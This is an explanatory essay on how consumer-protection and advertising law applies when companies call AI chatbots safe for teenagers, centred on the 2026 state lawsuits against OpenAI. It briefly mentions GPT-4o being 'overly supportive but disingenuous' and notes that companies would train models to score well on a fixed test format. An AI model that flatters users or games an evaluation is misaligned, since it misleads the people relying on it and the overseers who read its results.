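Advertisers are responsible for what their advertisements imply as well as what they literally say. If an advertisement has two reasonable interpretations and one is false, the advertiser is liable for the false one, even if only a significant minority of reasonable consumers would understand it that way. When an implied meaning isn't obvious, the FTC can show the advertisement to a sample of consumers and ask what they took it to mean.

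Under this test, if a survey showed that a significant minority of parents took "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" to mean that the risk was low, OpenAI would need evidence that it was low. The word "helps" would not remove that requirement. In its 2022 guidance on health products, the FTC warned that vague words such as "helps" and "may" are unlikely to qualify a claim adequately.

Florida's courts use a similar test. The *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI by the Florida Attorney General's Office cites a 2003 decision that defines a deceptive act as one "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. Under Florida law, judges must also give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, so the federal rules matter even though the FTC is not a party to the case.

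### Evidence before the claim

The FTC's 1984 *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation* explains how much evidence advertisers need. The FTC reasoned that anyone who makes a factual claim also implies that they have a reasonable basis for it. A company that calls its chatbot safe without such a basis has therefore misled its customers, even if the chatbot later turns out to be safe.

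The FTC considers six factors when it decides what counts as a reasonable basis.

| Factor | For a claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Parents can't check it for themselves | More |
| Type of product | It can affect a child's health | More |
| Harm if the claim is false | Parents may relax their supervision of a child at risk | More |
| Benefit if the claim is true | Families find a useful product | Less |
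| Cost of obtaining evidence | Tests of replies are fairly cheap, but a study of deaths would need millions of people | Less, for rare harms |
| What experts consider reasonable | Experts have no agreed standard for chatbots | Unclear |

For health and safety claims, the FTC usually expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning research that qualified people have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods that experts in the field accept. A clean incident record that nobody has checked is unlikely to qualify.

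A company must have evidence for a claim before making it. OpenAI published its first test scores for users under 18 in August 2026, at least two months after it posted the LinkedIn message that Florida cites. The rule doesn't require a company to publish its evidence, so this delay doesn't prove that OpenAI lacked a basis for the message. OpenAI could rely on unpublished tests from the spring, but tests first run in August would come too late.

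The evidence also has to fit the claim. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general text. According to the FTC, the tool had been trained to classify only academic writing. Workado settled. A company would make the same kind of mistake if it tested its chatbot on homework questions and then called it safe for teenagers.

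If the FTC takes a company to court, it still has to prove its case. But it can demand the company's evidence and ask experts whether that evidence is good enough. It doesn't have to prove that the product is dangerous, which for a chatbot could take years of research.

### "Tests show" and puffery

A company that cites evidence in an advertisement must have at least the kind and amount it describes. If it says "tests show that teenagers are safer with our new model", it needs a study of teenagers. OpenAI's system cards would not be enough, because they report how models reply to prepared conversations. They could support a narrower claim, for example that GPT-6 Astra broke OpenAI's rules for minors less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test.

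Advertisers don't need evidence for puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. "The best coffee in the world" is a typical example. OpenAI might argue that "Built with safety in mind" is also too vague to be a factual claim. Judges in shareholder lawsuits have sometimes accepted that argument about companies' general statements of commitment to safety, and it may well work for OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission.

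The argument is weaker for a phrase on a page about parental controls, because parents read that page to find out whether their children will be safe. Context mattered in a 2015 case in which taxi companies sued Uber for claiming to offer the "safest rides on the road". Uber called the phrase puffery, but the judge let the case continue because a reasonable customer could conclude that Uber's rides were measurably safer than taxi rides.

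### The NGL Labs case

The FTC has already acted against a company over claims that AI kept teenagers safe. NGL Labs ran an anonymous messaging app and said that "world class AI content moderation" filtered out bullying and other harmful messages. In July 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that this was false and that cyberbullying was widespread on the app. They also accused NGL of marketing the app to children, sending users fake messages that seemed to come from people they knew, and charging for hints about who had written them.

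NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations, and the case doesn't bind later courts. But it shows that the FTC treats a claim about a safeguard as a claim that the safeguard works. NGL had some moderation software, but that was no defence if the software let most of the bullying through.

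A chatbot developer could fairly object that NGL is an extreme comparison. The fake messages alone would have been enough for a deception case, and OpenAI publishes test results that show some of its safeguards working. The comparison is closest for parental alerts. A company that told parents it would alert them when a child is in danger, while its own staff knew that most alerts fail, would be in much the same position as NGL was with its filter.

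### Britain and the European Union

British and EU rules put more of the burden on the advertiser. The British advertising code requires companies to have documentary evidence before they publish any claim that consumers are likely to regard as objective and that evidence could prove. The Advertising Standards Authority can treat the claim as misleading if the evidence is inadequate. It can't impose fines, but since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority, a government regulator, has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

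The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices requires member states to let courts or regulators demand evidence for a company's factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is insufficient. An Irish regulator who asked for proof that a chatbot was safe for teenagers could therefore win if the company's evidence was inadequate, without showing that the chatbot had harmed anyone. The directive also protects groups who are especially vulnerable because of their age, by having courts and regulators assess a claim as an average member of that group would understand it. Like American law, the directive allows obvious exaggeration.

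### What the states allege against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Besides the two phrases about safety, the state objects to OpenAI's suggestion that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety and to its failure to warn of dangers such as self-harm and addiction. It also says ChatGPT misleads users by using "I" and emotional language as though it were human. In a separate fraud claim, Florida alleges OpenAI knew or should have known that ChatGPT was not safe for teenagers.

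The state wants damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a permanent order against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. The total penalty would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. If it counted one violation for each of 1,000 parents who had seen a false claim, the maximum would be $10 million.

Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than the complaint suggests. The Florida Attorney General's Office says that every investigation of adolescents' use of ChatGPT "leads to the same result", which overstates the agreement among studies. To argue that teenagers are becoming addicted, it cites the month-long study by Fang and colleagues, but the participants were adults who chose how much to use ChatGPT. Florida mostly argues that OpenAI's statements are false. It might be easier to prove that OpenAI had no reasonable basis for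 them, because Florida would not then have to show how much harm ChatGPT causes.

The case has so far been mostly about procedure. OpenAI moved it to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September a federal judge sent it back to state court because the federal court had no jurisdiction over the state's claims (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI had misled anyone.

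On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the state wants OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, keep minors in Florida off the product and develop no new models without independent safety guardrails. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

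Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that each state sued in its own courts under its consumer protection laws. According to the article, the states also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. They want civil penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT and limits on OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves.

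The eight states differ in emphasis. Nebraska accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe for minors (Kleiber, 2026, *Nebraska AG Hilgers files lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging harm to children*). Iowa focuses on missing warnings and restrictions, particularly for minors (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). A missing warning can be deceptive if it leaves parents with a false impression, so OpenAI could lose on this point even if it never used the word "safe".

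Oregon filed its own lawsuit against OpenAI over child safety in November, according to *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (Campbell, 2026). No court appears to have decided yet whether any of OpenAI's statements about teenagers was deceptive.

Attorneys general can overclaim too. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) reports that when West Virginia sued, its attorney general, JB McCuskey, said there were "no guardrails for conversations about suicides, school shootings or self-harm". Yet the Youth AI Safety Institute, in a harsh assessment published a week earlier, had found that some guardrails worked, so the dispute should be about how often they fail.

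### How OpenAI has answered

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". OpenAI also calls for industry-wide policies. Levy adds that the company says outside experts review its policies and the model's behaviour.

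Saying that no system is perfect doesn't answer the states' main complaint, because an imperfect product can be either safe or dangerous. It is a good answer only to people who think "safe" means that no harm will ever occur. "Industry-leading" compares a company with its competitors. If OpenAI used the term in an advertisement and a court did not consider it puffery, OpenAI would need to have tested its rivals' protections as well as its own.

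Sam Altman has argued more candidly, in remarks to Politico reported by Opsahl, that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, replied that "we refuse to accept that". Altman is right that nearly every useful product harms somebody, and Bird's position, taken literally, would rule out cars and swimming pools. But if OpenAI believes some harm to users is acceptable, parents need to know how much harm the company expects before they decide whether they agree.

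In other cases, OpenAI has questioned whether product law applies to chatbots. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three private lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product. That argument could help OpenAI against Florida's claims that ChatGPT's design is defective, but it would do little against the deception claims, because Florida's consumer law also covers services.

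### What happened to Meta

Recent cases against Meta give some idea of what a state can win. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law by making false or misleading statements and taking unfair advantage of children's inexperience. The state had argued that Meta hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about the platforms' effects on children's mental health. The jury set penalties of $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal.

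Unlike that verdict, the claims against OpenAI are still allegations. The verdict also concerned social media, so it doesn't settle what a chatbot company may say. But it suggests that a company's internal records can matter more in court than outside research, because a jury can compare what the company told parents with what its staff knew. In the OpenAI cases, the states could ask for unpublished records such as the error rates of age prediction or the share of crises in which a parent received an alert.

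In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended another trial, over teenagers' social media addiction, and resolved claims by nearly every state. Levy reports that Meta must add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The measures apply only to Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. The settlement ended the case without a ruling on the disputed facts, so it doesn't establish how much evidence a company needs before it calls a product safe.

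### Who should do the testing

Lawsuits usually come after people have relied on a claim. Legislators could instead specify in advance what evidence a company must have, and they have four main regulatory models to choose from.

| Standard | Who does the work | What a good result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | The company | The chatbot followed the company's rules on messages it chose | The company decides what to test and what to publish |
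| Outside tests before release | An independent evaluator | One version met a public standard | The tests measure replies, not harm, and updates make them out of date |
| Audit | An outside auditor with access to records | The company's figures are accurate and it followed its procedures | The procedures themselves may be poor |
| Clinical-style trial | Researchers, with users who consent | How the chatbot affected people, compared with a similar group | It is slow and usually too small to detect rare harms |

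The most detailed proposal for outside tests is the *Safe AI for Kids Act*, a model state bill published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced AI. Before a company could release a chatbot that minors might use, an evaluator would have to certify that it met the state's standards. The evaluation would cover mental health, physical harm, use of minors' data, age-appropriate design and financial exploitation. It would have to include long conversations and simulated minors of different ages, and the evaluator's report would be public.

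The state would assign the company an evaluator from a list and pay the evaluator from a fund that companies contribute to. No evaluator could evaluate the same company more than twice in a row. Good evidence supports this part of the bill. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, as was usual. Others had randomly assigned auditors, paid from a central fund, whose work inspectors sometimes checked. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit.

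The bill also partly addresses misjudged age by treating a company as knowing that a user is a minor once the user types their age or school year. If such a law had applied when the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers told ChatGPT they were 13, OpenAI would have had a legal duty to protect those accounts as minors' accounts from then on.

Frequent updates are a harder problem. The Future of Life Institute would require a new evaluation at least once a year and after any substantive change to the model, content policies or safety filters. This would stop companies from relying on tests of an old model. But a company that discovered its filter missed a new way of describing suicide might have to wait for an evaluator before releasing a fix. A better rule would let companies make urgent safety repairs at once and have them evaluated soon afterwards.

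The bill leaves the pass mark to a state agency, which would have 180 days to write the standards. The agency would have to decide, for example, whether a chatbot that mishandles one in 100 simulated crises should pass. Whatever it chose, a certificate would show that the chatbot had met the standard, but not that it rarely harmed real teenagers. The institute seems to recognise this, because the bill would also make a company pay for injuries its chatbot caused, even if the company had taken all reasonable care.

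Audits are already compulsory in some fields. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor could check whether a chatbot company had counted its failed alerts correctly, which would make its published figures more trustworthy. But a company with no procedure for testing long conversations could pass the audit even if its chatbot was dangerous in them.

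The strictest rule, requiring a clinical-style trial for every safety claim, would sometimes be the wrong choice. A trial makes sense for a claim that a chatbot reduces loneliness, since a few hundred participants can be enough. Requiring one for a claim about rare deaths would effectively ban the claim, because the trial would need too many participants. A company that says only that parents can block ChatGPT at night just needs to show that the block works.

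### Whether any law defines "safe"

Three state laws on companion chatbots are already in force. Two of them, New York's and California's, require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. California also requires companies to tell users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Neither law sets a test that a product must pass before its maker may call it safe.

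California's new law on risk assessments comes closer, but a company can assess a risk without reducing it to an acceptable level. Congress has not filled the gap. According to Carolino, Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach complained in October that Congress had deliberated about AI for more than a year while OpenAI harmed the public. For now, a company that advertises a chatbot as safe has to follow the general rules on deception, which are flexible enough to cover chatbots but don't specify how many tests it must run.

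### Evidence for each meaning of "safe"

The evidence a company needs also depends on which of the five meanings of "safe" its audience will understand.

| Reading | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| No harm will occur | No realistic amount of evidence would be enough |
| The risk is acceptable | A stated limit on risk, and a safety case that outsiders have reviewed, with measured failure rates for each hazard, error rates for age prediction and continued monitoring |
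| It is safer than the alternative | A trial or careful comparison between similar people who use the chatbot and people who use the named alternative |
| It meets a stated rule or test | Results from that test on the current version, preferably from an outside evaluator |
| It has safeguards | Proof that each feature is switched on for the users in question, and tests of how often it works |

A company that advertises a chatbot simply as "safe for teens" can't choose the meaning that is easiest to prove. If a significant minority of reasonable parents would take the claim to mean that the risk is acceptable, the FTC's test requires evidence that the risk is acceptable, and a list of safeguards would not be enough.

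## Wording that does not claim more than the evidence shows

A company that lacks the evidence to call its chatbot "safe for teens" can still tell parents something true and useful, as long as it claims no more than its evidence shows. To do that, it needs to name the hazard, the users, the chatbot version, the date, the test and the testers. It also needs to give the failure rate with its uncertainty and report bad results as well as good ones.

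### What each missing detail hides

Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot "responds safely to teenagers 98% of the time", based on a test in September 2026. Staff used accounts in teen mode to send version 4 of the chatbot 500 single messages about self-harm, written in the style of 16- and 17-year-olds. Ten replies broke the company's rules.

The advertisement doesn't name the hazard, so the mother of a girl who is starving herself may assume that the 98% figure covers eating disorders too. In OpenAI's August tests for under-18s, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 2.3% of the self-harm cases but 19% of the eating disorder cases. The word "teenagers" is also too broad. The father of a 13-year-old would assume that the company had tested messages like his son's, and that the result still applied if his son gave a false age.

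When a result is given without a version and a date, readers assume it describes the chatbot on sale today. Critics can also mislead people by leaving these out. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all the allegations in the October lawsuits may date from before August, when OpenAI launched its teen mode. The states answer that the current version may be no less dangerous. Readers of an undated accusation won't know that whether the current version is any safer is in dispute.

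If the company doesn't describe the test, a parent will probably take 98% to mean that 2 in 100 of their own child's conversations will go wrong. The real share could be much lower or higher, because the staff sent only single messages, all of them about self-harm.

Ten failures in 500 messages is a failure rate of 2%, and is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 4% on similar messages. One failure in 50 is also 2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 11%. A parent who saw only "2%" would trust both results equally, so companies should report the counts as well as the percentage. They should also give the failure rate instead of the success rate, because an improvement from 98% to 99% looks trivial even though it halves the number of bad replies.

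When a company doesn't say who ran a test, readers may assume an independent laboratory did. Outside testers should disclose their interests too. In its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, the Youth AI Safety Institute says that its funders include makers of some products it evaluates, and that it has complete editorial independence. Before listing the safeguards that failed, the institute also reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play. A reader told only about the failures would conclude that nothing worked.

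Suppose the invented company also ran 100 long conversations, and the chatbot broke the rules in 12 of them. The company could honestly say: "In September 2026, our staff sent version 4, in teen mode, 500 single messages about self-harm, written in the style of 16- and 17-year-olds. It broke our rules in 2% of its replies (likely range 1% to 4%). It also broke them in 12 of 100 long conversations (likely range 7% to 20%). We have not tested messages from younger teenagers."

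Few people would read all that on a poster. The company could put the details on a web page, but the poster would still have to be true on its own. It could read, "Version 4 mishandled 2% of our test messages about self-harm, and 12% of long conversations." When version 5 replaces version 4, the company should withdraw the claim or repeat the test. Otherwise parents will think the old results apply to the new model.

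### Rules on wording in other industries

American pesticide makers may not call their products safe. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Labeling Requirements for Pesticides and Devices* treats a label as false or misleading if it uses words such as "safe", "harmless" or "nontoxic to humans and pets", even with the qualifier "when used as directed". The Environmental Protection Agency generally has to register a pesticide before anyone can sell it, so the ban covers products that a regulator has already reviewed. The equivalent claim for a chatbot would be "safe when parents use the controls", which would offer no assurance about teenagers whose parents don't use them.

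Several other parts of the pesticide rule would suit chatbots. It prohibits true statements that give a false impression, misleading product names, and vague comparisons such as "Among the least toxic chemicals known". If a product's chemical composition changes significantly over time, the label must give a date after which nobody may sell or use it. The EPA warned in 2021 that even claiming a product is "free of" a named ingredient may mislead buyers into thinking it is safer than others. "No romantic role-play" could likewise lead a parent to think a chatbot is safer than others, although the claim covers only one hazard.

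The pesticide rule also forbids manufacturers from giving an ingredient's percentage as a range, since they control how much goes into the bottle. Chatbot developers should give failure rates as ranges, because they can only estimate them from a sample and a single number would hide the uncertainty.

A chatbot company could fairly object that pesticides are poisons, while its product mostly helps with homework. A complete ban on the word "safe" would also stop a company with a strong, independently reviewed safety case from stating its conclusion plainly. But the company could still publish its specific results, so parents would lose little useful information.

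Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading output. Texas considered the figure "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The state announced a settlement with the company in September 2024, in the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*.

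Pieces must now explain in its marketing what its metrics mean and how it calculates them, and disclose any known risk of error, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG over Product Safety*. Kelley Drye adds that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its figures. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately. The settlement therefore doesn't establish that the rate was wrong.

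Hospitals need the definition because "1 per 100,000" could refer to notes, sentences or words. If it meant sentences, and we assume 50 sentences per note, about one note in 2,000 would contain a severe error. A hospital that produced 1,000 notes a day would get one such note every two days. By the rule of three, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 notes, sentences or words, depending on the definition, without finding a severe error to support the claim with 95% confidence.

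Some AI laws since 2025 also restrict wording, though no AI law appears to ban the word "safe". One California law prohibits companies from using terms that imply a licensed health professional is providing a chatbot's advice. Another, on the most capable AI models, prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It defines catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so it usually wouldn't cover a false claim about teenagers and self-harm.

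### Six claims rewritten

The figures for "no known incidents" are invented. The others come from OpenAI or from outside tests of ChatGPT.

| Claim | Evidence held | Wording that evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe for teens" | OpenAI's August 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Luna | "In our August 2026 test of hard conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna broke our rules for under-18s in 2.3% of self-harm cases and 19% of eating disorder cases. The test does not show how many teenagers come to harm." |
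| "Safe by default" | In teen mode, a filter on sensitive content is on from the start. OpenAI had published no error rates for age prediction at the launch | "In teen mode, a filter reduces sensitive content, and your teenager can't turn it off. We will mistake some teenagers for adults, and we have not published how many." |
| "No known incidents" | Invented: 30,000 teenage users over six months, no reports of serious injury, and no search for cases | "From April to September 2026, nobody reported a serious injury among our 30,000 teenage users. We did not look for cases. If we hear of only one injury in ten, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000." |
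| "Reduces harmful replies by 65–80%" | OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 | "We estimate that, in real use, our October 2025 model broke our rules on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance 65% to 80% less often than our August model. We have published how often each model broke them on hard test conversations, but not in real use." |
| "Developed with experts" | More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI in one or more ways | "In 2025, more than 170 clinicians wrote sample replies, analysed or rated our models' replies, or advised us. Their help does not certify that ChatGPT is safe." |
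| "Stronger built-in safety protections" | The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests before and after the launch of teen mode | "In an outside test, ChatGPT suggested a trusted adult more often after the launch. It named a hotline in 23% of replies that called for a crisis resource, down from 33%." |

For the first row, OpenAI would also have to give the number of conversations each percentage is based on, so that readers could work out the uncertainty.

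The 65–80% claim also depends on the comparison. OpenAI compared its October model with the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians who rated more than 1,800 replies compared the same model with the older GPT-4o and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies. The two comparisons used different conversations and judges, so both results could be correct. OpenAI put the larger reduction in the summary at the top of its post. Describing either result as a reduction in "harmful" replies would be inaccurate, because a reply can break a rule without hurting anyone.

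"Developed with experts" misleads parents if they take it to mean that the experts approved the product. An adviser may be more cautious than the company. For example, in the July 2026 post *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, OpenAI quotes Vidhya Ramalingam, whose organisation Moonshot advised the company on preventing violence. She calls notifying parents "one of many measures that will be needed" to keep young people safer.

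### True statements under misleading headlines

The body of the July post is also more carefully worded than its title. OpenAI writes that its protections are "designed to reduce exposure" to unsuitable content and acknowledges that there is "more to do". The post gives no failure rates. Someone who saw only the title on social media would conclude that safe AI for teenagers already exists and that the only question is whether they may use it.

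A product name can mislead even more people, because it appears wherever the product does. Parents might think "ChatGPT for Teens" is like a children's medicine, whose makers have worked out the right dose for that age. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes it as a collection of settings, instructions, filters and interface features that OpenAI switches on in ChatGPT. The name does help parents find those features, and a teenager is probably better off with most of them than without. But "ChatGPT with teen settings" would help parents just as much while implying less about how well the product suits teenagers.

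Companies should hold titles and names to the same standard as the text below them. To check a title, a company could show it alone to a few hundred parents and ask how likely the chatbot is to mishandle a conversation about suicide. If most parents gave a much lower figure than the company's own tests found, the company should change the title.

### Small print and reassured parents

Companies often try to correct broad claims with disclaimers, but most people don't read them. In a 2014 study, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child. Almost all agreed, and 98% missed the clause.

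Disclaimers can fail even when people see them. The FTC tested advertisements in which satisfied customers described their results, with a clear and prominent notice that those results were not typical. Many viewers still believed the results were typical, and the FTC concluded that such notices did not adequately correct that impression. The advertisements were for things like diet products, so the finding may not apply exactly to chatbots. But it is a good reason to narrow the claim instead of adding "ChatGPT can make mistakes" underneath.

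False reassurance matters most if it changes what parents do. Torney and Radesky warn that unreliable alerts may give parents "a false sense of safety". This is expert judgement, not a study result, but research on other safety measures makes it plausible. The economist Kip Viscusi studied poisonings among young children after the United States required child-resistant caps on aspirin. He found no clear benefit from the caps and estimated about 3,500 extra poisonings a year from other painkillers, which he attributed to parents becoming less careful. Barbara Morrongiello and colleagues found that as children progressed through swimming lessons, parents thought their children needed less supervision.

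A safeguard can still help even if it makes parents less watchful. Gregory Rodgers estimated that child-resistant packaging for prescription drugs had cut child deaths by about 45%. The result depends on how well the safeguard works and how much parents relax. Suppose a mother would notice half of her son's crises unaided, but only 20% once she relied on alerts. If alerts caught 60% of crises, independently of what she noticed, she would learn of 68% and he would be better off. If they caught only 20%, she would learn of 36%, fewer than without alerts. With these invented figures, alerts have to catch 37.5% of crises to make up for her lost attention. In the Institute's tests on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, the alerts didn't catch any crises.

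### The penalty for honesty

A developer that follows these rules gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. The Florida Attorney General's Office quotes a 2023 technical report in which OpenAI warned that GPT-4 might give "advice on committing crimes". The state argues that OpenAI has therefore known about the danger for years. It also quotes a 2025 post in which OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

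Florida's use of these documents is not unreasonable, because a company that knows about a danger should act on it. The state also complains that ChatGPT's advertisements don't mention that the chatbot can be wrong. A warning in a technical report shows that the company knew of a problem, but hardly any parents will see the warning there. OpenAI would have had a better defence if it had put the same warning in its advertisements.

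Keeping quiet about known dangers is also risky. New Mexico won its case against Meta partly by arguing that the company had hidden what it knew. But a company that has never measured its failures has no records of them for a court to find, so lawsuits over known dangers can discourage companies from testing at all.

Customers may penalise honesty too. A parent comparing a chatbot whose developer reports a 2% failure rate with one whose developer gives no figure may well choose the second, even if its true rate is 6%. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information. In theory, parents should assume the worst about a company that publishes nothing, so every company except the worst would gain by publishing.

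One remedy is for regulators to make every company publish the same figures in the same format, as food makers must do for sugar and salt. The silent company would then have to publish its 6%. OpenAI has called for global standards on AI safety for young people. Estimating a failure rate of about 2% to within one percentage point takes roughly 750 independent conversations. Testing five hazards for each of two age groups would take 7,500 conversations, or about 625 hours of grading at five minutes each. OpenAI could easily afford that for every new model, but a company with three employees might not. Companies would also train their models to do well on whatever the format measured, so regulators would have to keep changing the test conversations. That would make results harder to compare from year to year.

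Legislators could also protect companies that disclose failures. In American federal courts, people who sue over an injury generally can't use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, because allowing this might discourage repairs. Another federal law keeps certain road safety data out of lawsuits so that local governments will be willing to collect it. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 2003, in a case that began when a man whose wife had died in a crash in Washington state asked for the county's accident records.

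His case shows the drawback of such protection. The records that help officials prevent more deaths may also be the ones a family needs to prove why someone died. A company could even publish its most damaging findings to keep them out of court. A narrower law could stop people from using a published failure rate, by itself, as proof that a company acted wrongly, but still let them use its emails, test records and release decisions. It could protect only companies that published every required figure on time. Courts would still have to decide whether a company that published a 19% failure rate had then done enough to reduce it.
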